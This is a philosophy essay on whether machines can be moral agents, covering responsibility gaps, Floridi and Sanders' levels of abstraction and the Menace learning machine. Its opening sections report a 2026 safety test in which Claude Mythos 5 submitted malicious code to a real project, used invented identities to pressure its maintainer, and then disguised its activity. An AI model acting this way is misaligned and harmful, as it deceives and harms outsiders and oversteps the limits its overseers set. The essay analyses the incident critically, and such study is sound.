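# Can Machines That Behave Badly Be Moral Agents? The Case Against Human-Centred Responsibility

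## Moral agents, responsibility and the usual view of machines

The debate over machine moral agency in the philosophy of technology is about whether a computer program or a robot can itself do right or wrong, or whether the right and wrong of what it does always belong to the people who build and use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that Western philosophy has traditionally reserved moral agency for human beings, and reports that most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents if the term implies moral responsibility. Since the 1990s, a minority has argued that the traditional view is mistaken or out of date.

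A test in Britain in July 2026 illustrates the dispute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had asked several of them to break into a simulated network and fetch a protected piece of data. One was Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted people who had no part in the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real, publicly used software project, and used accounts it had created for invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

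People had helped create the conditions for this. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the systems could do. In a number of runs, a mistake in the written task also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake explains only part of what happened, since the agent also overstepped in runs where the instructions were workable. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or told it not to. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned action against outsiders in ten runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

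The two organisations published further analyses on the same day in October, but used different terms. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, wrote of failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits on its task. That description could also apply to a simple machine part, such as a faulty valve. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026), a charge ordinarily made against a person. It also recognised something like a mitigating circumstance, rating the overreach somewhat less severe than in an earlier case because Mythos 5 had tried the permitted methods first and the faulty instructions had left them little chance of success.

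On the human-centred view, only people did wrong, whether at AISI, at Anthropic or at both. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders hold that a machine can itself be the accountable source of a bad action, even though it deserves no blame. The philosophers Daniel Dennett, John Sullins and Christian List argue that a sufficiently capable machine could be fully responsible, as a person is.

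### What a moral agent is

In the plainest sense, an agent is whoever performs an action, and the patient is whoever or whatever the action affects. In July the maintainer was the patient. A *moral* patient is something that can itself be wronged or benefited, which is true of a software project's maintainer but not of the project. Something can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. A baby, for example, can be wronged but is not capable of wronging anyone. So an argument for treating a machine as a moral agent does not by itself show that anyone could wrong the machine.

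Philosophers and engineers use the word "agent" differently, and mixing the two uses causes much confusion. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) explains that, for philosophers, an action is behaviour that comes from states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. John acts when he drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that milk will help, but when he blinks because sand has got into his eye, the blink merely happens to him. For engineers, an artificial agent is any software or robot that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human direction, and Mythos 5 was obviously one. Whether it was also an agent in the philosophers' sense depends on whether it had beliefs and aims or whether talk of them is only a convenient way to describe it.

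A moral agent is something whose acts can be morally right or wrong. What else the title requires is the matter in dispute, and Brey, a philosopher of technology, supplies the usual starting point. He finds no agreed definition in the literature, but he extracts three features that existing definitions tend to share and calls the result the standard conception:

- A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong.
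- Others expect it to keep to moral standards.
- It is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. (Brey's "accountable" means that a community with shared standards can hold the agent to them. Floridi and Sanders use the word quite differently.)

Brey illustrates the capacity for moral judgement with someone who finds a wallet, considers what to do, concludes that it ought to go to the police, forms the intention to take it there, and does so. Others expect such a person to behave well in the sense that they demand it. They know that people often keep the wallets they find, but still think nobody should. Because people can act morally and others rightly expect it of them, they are responsible for what they do and can appropriately be praised or blamed. Brey concludes that, on this conception, only adult, rational human beings qualify as moral agents, which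 excludes small children, animals, inanimate objects and adults who cannot tell right from wrong.

Mythos 5 can produce correct moral judgements. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI's researchers replayed the incident, the model often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Many people also do what they know is wrong, and they are still regarded as moral agents. The model's conduct is therefore not enough to support a sceptic's claim that its judgements were only words.

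The expectation is harder to classify. AISI gave no instruction against deceiving outsiders because the need for one had not been clear with models whose training is meant to make them behave as intended. AISI therefore relied on the model to show some restraint, but it may have done so only as a driver relies on brakes. A driver whose brakes fail has made a wrong prediction but has not been let down by the brakes. Brey's conception requires that someone be entitled to demand good conduct from Mythos 5 itself. Its makers and testers counted on good conduct, but that does not establish such an entitlement.

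Because Brey treats responsibility as a consequence of the other two features, there are two ways to argue that a machine is a moral agent. Dennett and Sullins try to show that a machine has, or could have, the capacities that make moral demands appropriate. Floridi and Sanders instead change the concept, so that responsibility is no longer part of what moral agency means. Citing the dictionary definition does not refute them. Brey, who is unwilling to call artefacts moral agents, grants that a concept should be judged mainly by its usefulness, meaning whether it helps people see important things without hiding others. The disagreement is therefore partly about what machines can do and partly about which concept serves people better in dealing with them.

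### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has caused at least as much trouble as "agent". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished its main senses in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). To illustrate them, suppose that a pipe freezes and bursts in a rented flat, and the water brings down the ceiling of the flat below. The frost is *causally* responsible because it burst the pipe, but nobody blames it. The caretaker has *role* responsibility for the pipes because looking after them is part of his job. He fulfilled his duties by insulating the pipe in the autumn and warning every tenant to leave the heating on. The landlord is *liable* because her contracts require her to pay for water damage whoever is at fault. The tenant is *morally* responsible because he understood the warning and could easily afford the heating, but turned it off before he went away for a fortnight.

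Hart's own classification is a little different. He treated moral responsibility as a counterpart of legal liability, with blame replacing the court's sanction. He also included capacity responsibility, the ordinary ability to understand what conduct is required and to control one's behaviour. That ability is close to what Brey puts first in the standard conception.

Nobody in the debate about machines denies that Mythos 5 was causally responsible for the malicious submission, just as the frost was for the burst pipe. Newspapers use the word in this causal sense when they report that a software fault was responsible for a cancelled flight. AISI had role responsibility for the exercise, since its staff had the job of designing it and keeping its effects inside the test. Liability is assigned by law, sometimes to a party who did nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about moral responsibility,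 which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did, and about whether there is some further status between that and mere causation.

Someone is answerable for a harm if others can call on them to explain it and make amends. AISI acted as an answerable body when it told GitHub, which hosts the software project, what had happened, helped to remove what the agent had left there, contacted others the agent had affected, and published a list of its own errors. One can owe all of this without deserving blame, just as the landlord owes the neighbours a repaired ceiling. The distinction matters for machines because victims often want an explanation and a remedy at least as much as a culprit, and someone may be able to provide both even when it is not appropriate to blame anyone.

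### When moral responsibility applies

Philosophers disagree about moral responsibility, but most accounts share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it. They must have known, or been able to consider, what the action might lead to. And they must have acted freely. Someone who fails to meet any one of these conditions normally has an excuse, such as "I had nothing to do with it", "I could not have known" or "I had no choice".

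AISI clearly meets the causal condition. It opened the internet connection, disabled the filters and wrote the task, and if it had not, Mythos 5 would never have contacted the maintainer. Anthropic also contributed, by training the model. But the causal condition is easy to meet. GitHub contributed too, by running a site where strangers can propose changes to one another's code, and it would be odd to blame GitHub. Who is responsible therefore depends mostly on the other conditions.

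Whether ignorance excuses someone depends on what people in that line of work know at the time. The encyclopedia includes a case, described by Friedman in 1990, of a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. Such programs were nearly new then, and Friedman asked whether someone can be negligent about consequences that were truly unforeseen. Today nobody would accept that excuse. AISI's excuse is weaker than the programmer's but stronger than that of someone who released a worm today. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated that an agent would use its internet access against real people, but also that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and had failed to revisit that judgement quickly enough. This admission considerably weakens its claim of ignorance, and anyone who repeats the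 arrangement after July 2026 will hardly be able to claim ignorance at all.

It is unclear whether the machine meets the knowledge condition. In its August report, AISI could not say with certainty when the agent "understood" that its actions were real, or how far it took the maintainer to be part of a fictional exercise. An honest and reasonable mistake of that kind would excuse a human being. For example, an actor who kills someone with a gun he has every reason to think is a stage pistol is not a murderer. But the machine would need such an excuse only if it could be to blame in the first place.

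The encyclopedia calls freedom probably the most important of the conditions and also one of the most contested. People rarely blame someone who acted under coercion, and they give little credit for good behaviour when no other behaviour was possible. A car with an alcohol lock will not start until the driver passes a breath test, so its driver shows no special virtue by setting off sober. Beyond such clear cases, philosophers disagree about what free action requires, and some doubt that human beings are capable of it. Engineers call a system "autonomous" when it can carry out complex tasks for long periods, in unpredictable surroundings, without a human in control. Moral philosophers use the word for a person who acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can govern her conduct by them. Mythos 5 was highly autonomous in the engineers' sense, but that does not establish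 whether it was autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

### The user, the tool and the victim

These conditions help explain why most people have not felt any need to blame machines. Sullins calls the common view the "user, tool, and victim model", in which someone uses a piece of technology, the technology transmits the effect, and someone else suffers it. If a man breaks a window with a hammer, the hammer helps cause the damage, but it could not know or choose anything, so the man is to blame. If he took proper care and the head flew off because the hammer was badly made, the manufacturer is to blame. Either way, a human is to blame. Sullins writes that if a robot is simply a tool, then the morality of the situation lies entirely with its users, its designers or both.

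The philosopher David Gunkel traces the thought behind this model to what Martin Heidegger called the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology, on which any device is a means that people use for their own ends. On this definition, a jet engine or a computer is as much an instrument as a hammer. The definition also encourages the idea that artefacts are morally neutral and that morality lies only with the person who chooses and acts. Brey rejects this idea because artefacts shape what people do and how things turn out. For example, a car that flashes a warning until the driver fastens the seat belt has a moral effect, whoever deserves the credit for it. Someone can accept this and still keep the user, tool and victim model, because the model is about who is to blame and is compatible with tools making a large difference.

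On the usual view, AISI was the user in the July case, Mythos 5 the tool and the maintainer the intended victim. AISI did not mean the maintainer any harm, so it could only be accused of carelessness, and any charge against Anthropic would be that it supplied a dangerously defective product. The same reasoning distinguishes incidents that look alike to the victim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three other occasions when its models got into real computer systems without permission during tests. In those cases the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, whereas AISI had granted access deliberately. A defender of the usual view would look for a careless technician in those three cases and a poor decision in AISI's.

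AISI drew practical lessons in the same spirit. It promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests while they run, and check that the intended solution to each task is available. It added that good containment should not depend on whether a model chooses to test its boundaries. This is how people talk about a hazard they have a duty to control, and it seems sensible whatever one thinks about the moral standing of Mythos 5.

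Sullins nevertheless considers the model much too simple, and the July case suggests why. A burglar using a crowbar chooses the house and the window, but AISI chose neither the maintainer nor the method. It asked for a piece of data from a simulated network. What the model treats as the tool then selected a real person to deceive, invented colleagues to vouch for the code and tried to cover its traces. Defenders of the model can reply that careless people are to blame even for harms they neither wanted nor chose. A man who lights a bonfire in a dry wind is to blame if a neighbour's shed burns, though he didn't choose which shed. This reply works as long as some person could have foreseen harm of that general kind and had the means to prevent it. AISI had the means, and by its own account it was slow to reassess the risk. But if no one could reasonably have foreseen or prevented a harm, there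 would be nobody to blame under the model, even though there was a victim.

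## The argument that human-centred responsibility is outdated

The usual view could survive harms with nobody to blame if they were very rare. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that software makes the view much harder to defend. Teams write most programs, and managers' decisions may matter as much as programmers'. Specification writers and testers also affect the result. Developers use ready-made components whose origin and quality they may not know, and others keep changing the program while it is in use. A user can download and run software with one click, without seeing the code or learning who wrote it. Programs on the same system can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Some programs are the output of other programs, some behave partly at random, and some learn.

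### A strong thesis and a weak one

In 2004 Floridi and Sanders concluded that these difficulties defeat the outdated view that one can find "a human" accountable for certain kinds of software. When Floridi later revised the argument on his own, he restated the outdated view as the belief that "one or more human individuals can always be found accountable". This makes the thesis much weaker, though it looks like a clarification. The 2004 thesis is that no human is accountable for software of these kinds, while the later one is only that the search for an accountable individual sometimes fails.

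Suppose that a thousand programs of the relevant kind each cause a harm, and investigators find an accountable engineer in 999 cases. The strong thesis would then be false, but the weak one might still be true. The word "individuals" weakens the thesis further, because a company might be accountable in the remaining case. Floridi accepts that the complications may lead people to hold an organisation accountable, and that the traditional view is often perfectly appropriate. Someone who thinks that human beings answer for machines "singly or in groups" could accept all this with very little change to their view.

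The 2004 wording could also refer to a single person. Hardly anyone holds that exactly one human is always accountable, though, and team authorship alone would refute that view.

Most of the listed difficulties support the weak thesis at best. Managers, testers, suppliers and maintainers add to the number of people to consider, which makes it harder to find who is responsible but does not show that nobody is. Floridi and Sanders define the accountable party as the source of a good or bad action, so extra contributors would seem to mean extra sources. Hidden code and anonymous downloads make an author hard to identify, but the author still exists. Unforeseen interactions, machine-written programs and learning are more serious difficulties, because they cast doubt on whether anybody knew what would happen or could have prevented it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) objects that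 Floridi and Sanders did not explore this deeply enough. They left it unclear whether an agent that changes its own program can become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that learning does have this effect appeared in the same year, when Andreas Matthias published *The responsibility gap* (2004). He deals with moral and legal responsibility together. His reasoning comes down to five premises:

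1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they controlled, and control requires both knowledge and freedom.
2. An ordinary machine has a fixed range of behaviour, so either its maker or its operator controls it.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Human supervision cannot make up for this, because it is impossible or would defeat the purpose of having the machine.
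5. Society will not give up such machines.

It follows that there is a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly take the blame. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

His example of an ordinary case is a candle, where responsibility is divided between the user and the manufacturer, as with the hammer. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. The manufacturer of a more complicated device transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do.

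Sometimes nobody controls even an ordinary machine. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents.

In the next version of the story, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult the crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. When it falls into a hole this time, the operator has given no command. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and that he implemented it correctly. The vehicle chose its route based on experience it acquired on Mars.

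Matthias finds the same pattern in everyday examples. A lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. A more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Machines that learn by trial and error must make errors, so he denies that each error is evidence of a badly made product. People also can't always supervise these machines. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, which would be unnecessary if an expert were there to check every diagnosis.

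The cancer program, however, is a poor example of unpredictability. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. They could not predict which healthy patients would receive a frightening diagnosis, but they knew some would. Matthias replies, in a footnote about lifts, that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But such facts can matter to responsibility. A bus company that knows one in a hundred of its brakes will fail cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which one.

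The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a military commander who uses an autonomous weapon may have no control over a particular harm and still control the risk of it, as Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025). This is an objection to Matthias's third premise, not his first. The makers of the robot dog could not predict the collision, but they could foresee that a machine experimenting with its gait in family homes might hit someone, and they could have limited its speed. Matthias nearly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of their dangers.

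Control over risk does not close every responsibility gap. If the cancer program saves many lives where there is no pathologist, a hospital may be right to use it, and then nobody is at fault when a patient is harmed by a false diagnosis. Matthias is right about this case, but it resembles his first Mars vehicle, whose loss society absorbed. Learning may make blameless harms more common without making them a new kind of harm. A harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen would be a better example of a gap, though a machine that does not learn could also cause one.

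Even a real responsibility gap would not mean that the machine should fill it. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them is wrong because nobody can be responsible for what they do. He accepts much of Matthias's reasoning but rejects the idea that the machines are unavoidable, which is easier to do for weapons than for lifts.

### Harm from harmless acts

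In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) gives another reason for thinking that traditional ethics overlooks some harms, and it does not depend on learning. He describes "distributed moral actions", in which acts that are neither good nor bad in themselves combine to produce something good or bad. The standard example is overgrazing, where one more cow on the common does no noticeable harm, but the grass disappears if every farmer adds one.

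Floridi traces the difficulty to a logical feature of intention. If Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*, it does not follow that she means to cause *b*. Likewise, if Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that either of them means to cause *C*. If neither does, an ethics that assigns blame only for intentional acts leaves nobody to blame for *C*, however bad it is.

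Floridi proposes starting with the harm and tracing it back to everyone and everything that contributed to it. He treats each contributor as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they were not involved. The aim is to prevent further harm rather than to punish. He borrows the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule that holds people responsible for some harms without proof of fault, and partly from the way engineers train a neural network, where an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network.

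In two Dutch court cases, responsibility depended on how easily each party could fix the problem. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the country's Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily fix the problem. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others where the limit was three. The same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

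In both cases, acts that would have been harmless on their own combined into an offence, and the court still held people responsible. It did so by asking who could easily have corrected the situation, which is a question about control. Distributed harm therefore challenges the idea that blame requires a bad intention, but not the idea that people are responsible for what machines do. Adding a machine to the network would not reduce the people's responsibility either, because Floridi's rule makes every contributor *fully* responsible at the outset.

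One could object that this is unfair to people who meant no harm and were not careless. Floridi partly accepts this, saying that some cases are simply tragic. In the others, he says, everyone should know the rule beforehand, as Dutch cyclists do, and can act accordingly. But his answer works only for dangers that people can recognise in time, because knowing the rule is of little use to someone who has no idea that her otherwise harmless act will contribute to a disaster.

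### Many hands and the Therac-25

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offered a less radical diagnosis in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). By accountability she means something close to answerability, and she identifies four barriers to it:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who did what.
- Bugs: people regard errors in software as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them.
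- The computer as scapegoat: a bank clerk says that the computer made a mistake, and the inquiry stops there.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights of owners over their software but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since revisited the four barriers and argue that machine learning raises new difficulties similar to them.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, contributing to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several contributing factors, including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents,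 found it hard to blame any single person. Any one of these failings might not have been fatal on its own.

One operator testified that she had got used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. Blaming her alone would excuse whoever designed the messages, and blaming "the computer" would excuse everyone, including those responsible for inadequate testing, which is avoidable even if some bugs are inevitable.

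The Therac-25 did not use machine learning. Its accidents also differ from Floridi's distributed actions, because the individual contributions were not harmless in themselves. Several people did parts of their jobs badly and could have done them better. The case therefore counts against the strong thesis. Still, perhaps no single fault was serious enough to match the harm. A handful of ordinary lapses can look very small beside three deaths, which may explain why people feel that something is missing even after a thorough inquiry.

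Groups can produce a similar effect without any technology. Suppose a company will release a medical program only if it is both accurate and secure, and three managers vote on each point separately. Priya thinks it is both, Tom thinks it is accurate but insecure, and Lena thinks it is secure but inaccurate. Each point passes two to one, so the company releases a program that two of the three managers consider unfit for release.

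*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved mathematically that any collective decision procedure without a dictator must leave responsibility gaps or break responsibility into fragments. Few people would conclude that a voting procedure with such a gap is itself a moral agent, so a gap alone does not show that a machine is one.

### Whether people can decide that there will be no gap

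Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers lack the kind of intentions moral agents need. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), she argues that complexity never creates a responsibility gap by itself. She separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one. Engineers, funders, regulators and buyers might choose to develop and accept machines that nobody can understand or control. The public might also accept an arrangement in which nobody answers for what those machines do. The first choice does not commit anyone to the second, so any gap would exist because certain people wanted it or let it happen.

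Johnson's account of responsibility supports this. She thinks the important thing with machines is that some party is answerable to others who can impose consequences. Such relationships depend on shared expectations, and societies can change them. Engineers already answer for dangerous products, and strict liability applies to people who could not control the outcome. Johnson also sees a practical reason to keep humans answerable, since it pressures developers to make their machines safe.

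Matthias had described a choice between giving up learning machines and living with a responsibility gap. Johnson adds the option of keeping the machines and deciding who will answer for them. This reply is convincing about answerability but less convincing about blame. A town can make dog owners pay for every bite, but that rule does not make a careful owner careless. Similarly, if nobody was at fault, an agreement about who must explain and compensate does not make anyone blameworthy. However, people who knowingly release a machine they cannot control may well be at fault for doing so.

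The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a varied and changing practice in which people demand explanations, take offence, apologise and make repairs. If one response is unsuitable, another may be suitable. Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement to an older one about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. Sparrow thinks that someone must be responsible, by having capacities such as control, before others may hold them responsible. Tigard follows P.F. Strawson in starting from the practice of holding one another responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from the practice and still believes in gaps.

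Tigard's denial is therefore less of a refutation than it seems, because it rejects Matthias's control premise from the start. The practice-based view behind it also has trouble explaining why small children would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Defenders of the view reply that a response must also be fitting, but they then have to say what makes blame fitting, and control is an obvious candidate.

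### Control over AI agents

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that engineers should design machines for which people can be responsible, rather than lament that some machines make this impossible. The concept of meaningful human control is meant to specify what such design requires. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The *tracking* condition is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The *tracing* condition is that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

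The tracking and tracing conditions both develop the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, from whom Matthias also took his notion of control. Neither requires anyone to predict the machine's every movement. A self-driving car that brakes for a child satisfies the tracking condition even if its designers never imagined that encounter. In AISI's test in July, Mythos 5 failed the tracking condition because it kept to its assigned goal but not to its testers' reasons for leaving outsiders alone. The test came closer to meeting the tracing condition, since AISI's staff had set it up and the institute later admitted its errors. The two conditions set a standard for builders and users, but a system may not meet it, so harm can still occur where nobody had meaningful control.

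Recent papers on AI agents disagree about how often that will happen. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places Matthias among the "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be resolved, and contrasts them with "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to absorb any remaining uncertainty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) is closer to the fatalists. It points out that an agent's behaviour may depend on standing instructions, a user's request, text that the model itself generates, outside tools and other agents, so no user, developer or deployer has complete control and it is hard to blame one individual. But responsibility normally requires far less than complete control. People can be responsible for a dog, an employee or a car on an icy road without having complete control over it. And if it is hard to blame one individual, that may only mean that several are to blame.

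Part of the problem is a lack of evidence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps: in culpability, in people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, in the public's ability to obtain explanations from institutions, and in people's readiness to take care beforehand. *AUDITA* (2026) addresses the first and third with a system of certificates and records. A certificate shows what authority a person gave to an agent, and investigators can use the record of the agents' conduct to work out which actions caused the harm. This would help a great deal when many people were involved or the software was anonymous. If no one was in control, the system could not establish otherwise, though it might prove that control was absent.

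Delegation creates a further difficulty. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes "proxy gaps", which arise when a generative system represents a person but acts with some independence. Someone who lets an assistant negotiate for her may not understand how it arrives at an offer and may have little chance to stop it. But she chose to use the assistant, and its developer chose to provide it for that purpose, so both bear some responsibility even if neither chose the offer.

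Finding someone responsible is harder when the agent has no operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that some autonomous systems may have none, and that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force. An agent might earn enough online to pay for its own computing, go on trading for years after its owner has died, and then ruin a small business by a method that was unknown when he set it up. The owner cannot explain or repay anything, and the developer may have followed the best practice of the time. Johnson could fairly say that people chose to allow agents without a living, registered owner. That is a good reason to change the rules, but this victim would still have no one to blame.

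A case like this would establish the weak thesis. The agent itself would still be there, and someone could find it and stop or alter it.

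## How Floridi and Sanders define an artificial agent

Anyone who wants to deal with the machine itself first has to know which machines are agents. People disagree about this even in simple cases, and repeated attempts to list necessary and sufficient conditions have not settled it. Floridi and Sanders think these attempts fail because the people making them never state which features of a thing they are considering. They prefer the approach of Alan Turing, who in 1950 declined to define intelligence. He instead described a set-up in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and stated what would count as success. Floridi, in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, compares this with a driving test, which learners have to pass without anyone defining a competent driver in terms of eyesight, reaction times and coordination.

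### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders explain their method with a conversation in which Anne, Ben and Carole discuss an object while a newcomer overhears only part of what they say. Anne, who might buy the object, says it has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says its engine is not the original, its paint is new and its leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says the old engine consumed too much, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. The newcomer will probably guess that they are discussing a car, though it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane.

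The three do not contradict one another, because each is describing different features. Anne takes the view of an owner, Ben that of a mechanic and Carole that of an insurer. Floridi and Sanders call each of these views a level of abstraction, and they define it with concepts from computer science:

- A *typed variable* is a name together with the set of values it can take.
- An *observable* is a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of the object it represents.
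- A *level of abstraction* is a finite set of observables, with at least one member.

Suppose researchers in Oxford and Rome each record people's height as a number *h*. If one measures in feet and the other in metres, they have the same typed variable but different observables. The right values also depend on the purpose. For a traffic light in Rome, Floridi suggests an observable "colour" with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford, the observable needs a fourth value because red and amber shine together for part of the cycle. An engineer building the light needs a wavelength instead.

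A level with more observables is lower, or more concrete. If Delia joins the conversation and wants to know everything Anne and Ben mentioned, her level is lower than Anne's. "Higher" means only that the description leaves more out.

At any moment, the values of all the observables make up the object's *state*, and a change from one state to another is a *transition*. A transition is external if it involves input from the surroundings or output to them, and internal otherwise. The same event can be either, depending on the level of abstraction. If someone records a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator, the car reaches sixty miles an hour for no apparent reason, and the transition is internal. If the accelerator's position is also an observable, the transition is external, because the car is responding to its driver.

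Leaving things out can also make an orderly process look random. Floridi imagines watching chess from an angle that shows only which column each piece is in. A rook moving up its column seems to stand still, and the viewer can't tell whether a move will capture anything. The game looks almost random, even though the players are following strict rules.

### The three criteria

Floridi and Sanders begin with a very broad idea of an agent, as something that starts a change in its surroundings, produces an effect on them or exerts power over them. An earthquake does all this, so they add three criteria, which *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines as follows:

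- *Interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the transition rules by which its state changes.

Something is an agent at a given level if it meets all three criteria at that level. "Autonomy" here is a much weaker requirement than it is for engineers or moral philosophers. A clock is autonomous in this sense because its hands move when nobody is touching it.

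The table shows how things can fail. The rock, the pendulum and the thermostat are Floridi and Sanders' examples, and the others are additions.

| Object and conditions | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock, watched for ten seconds from ten metres away | No | No | No |
| A pendulum, ignoring gravity and air resistance | No | Yes | No |
| A hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and the patients' condition | Yes | No | No |
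| A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crossing lights that change on a timer or when someone presses a button | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chess program that receives no input and improves by playing itself | No | Yes | Yes |

The keyboard learns but does nothing until someone types, while the crossing lights need no prompting but follow the same rule every day. The table has no example of something adaptable that is neither interactive nor autonomous, and Floridi and Sanders found it difficult to think of one. Their examples of things that meet all three criteria include an email filter that learns which messages its user does not want and a company that revises its strategy.

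The conditions in the left-hand column are essential. Over centuries the rock erodes, and every day it absorbs heat that it gives off at night, so an observer with more time and better instruments would call it interactive. Floridi also says that the pendulum becomes adaptable once air resistance is taken into account, and interactive once the observer notices that it whistles as it swings. A whistling pendulum would then meet all three criteria and be an agent, which is hard to accept. The step about air resistance looks like a mistake, because the pendulum's rule need not have changed. A single fixed rule, for example that each swing is one per cent shorter than the last, can describe the slowing.

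### Menace, the matchbox machine

An observer often finds it difficult to tell whether a rule has changed or an unchanging rule is working on something hidden. Floridi and Sanders examine this difficulty through Menace (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), a machine that the British computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position that Menace, playing noughts, could face on its turn, with mirror images and rotations counted as the same position. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a free square.

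To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and plays in the square it stands for. A game uses five boxes at most. After the game, the operator adjusts every box used. If the game was lost, the operator throws away the bead taken from each box. If it was a draw, the operator puts back two beads of that colour, and if it was won, four.

Suppose a box offers three moves and contains one bead for each, so that every move has a probability of 1/3. If Menace wins, the drawn bead becomes four. There are now six beads in the box, and the probability of the winning move is 4/6, while each of the others has fallen to 1/6. After a draw it would have been 2/4. After a loss it would have been 0/2, and Menace would never make that move again. More generally, if *n* of the *N* beads in a box have the colour that was drawn, the probability changes from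 *n*/*N* to

- (*n* + 3)/(*N* + 3) after a win,
- (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) after a draw,
- (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) after a loss.

With more beads at the start, Menace learns more slowly. If there are ten for each of the three moves, a loss reduces the probability of repeating a move only from 10/30 to 9/29. This is useful because the method treats all the boxes used in a lost game alike, so a good opening move loses a bead for a blunder three moves later. Over many games the good moves nevertheless gain beads and the bad ones disappear, until Menace no longer loses, even though nobody has given it any strategy.

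Whether Menace is an agent depends on which of its features are among the observables:

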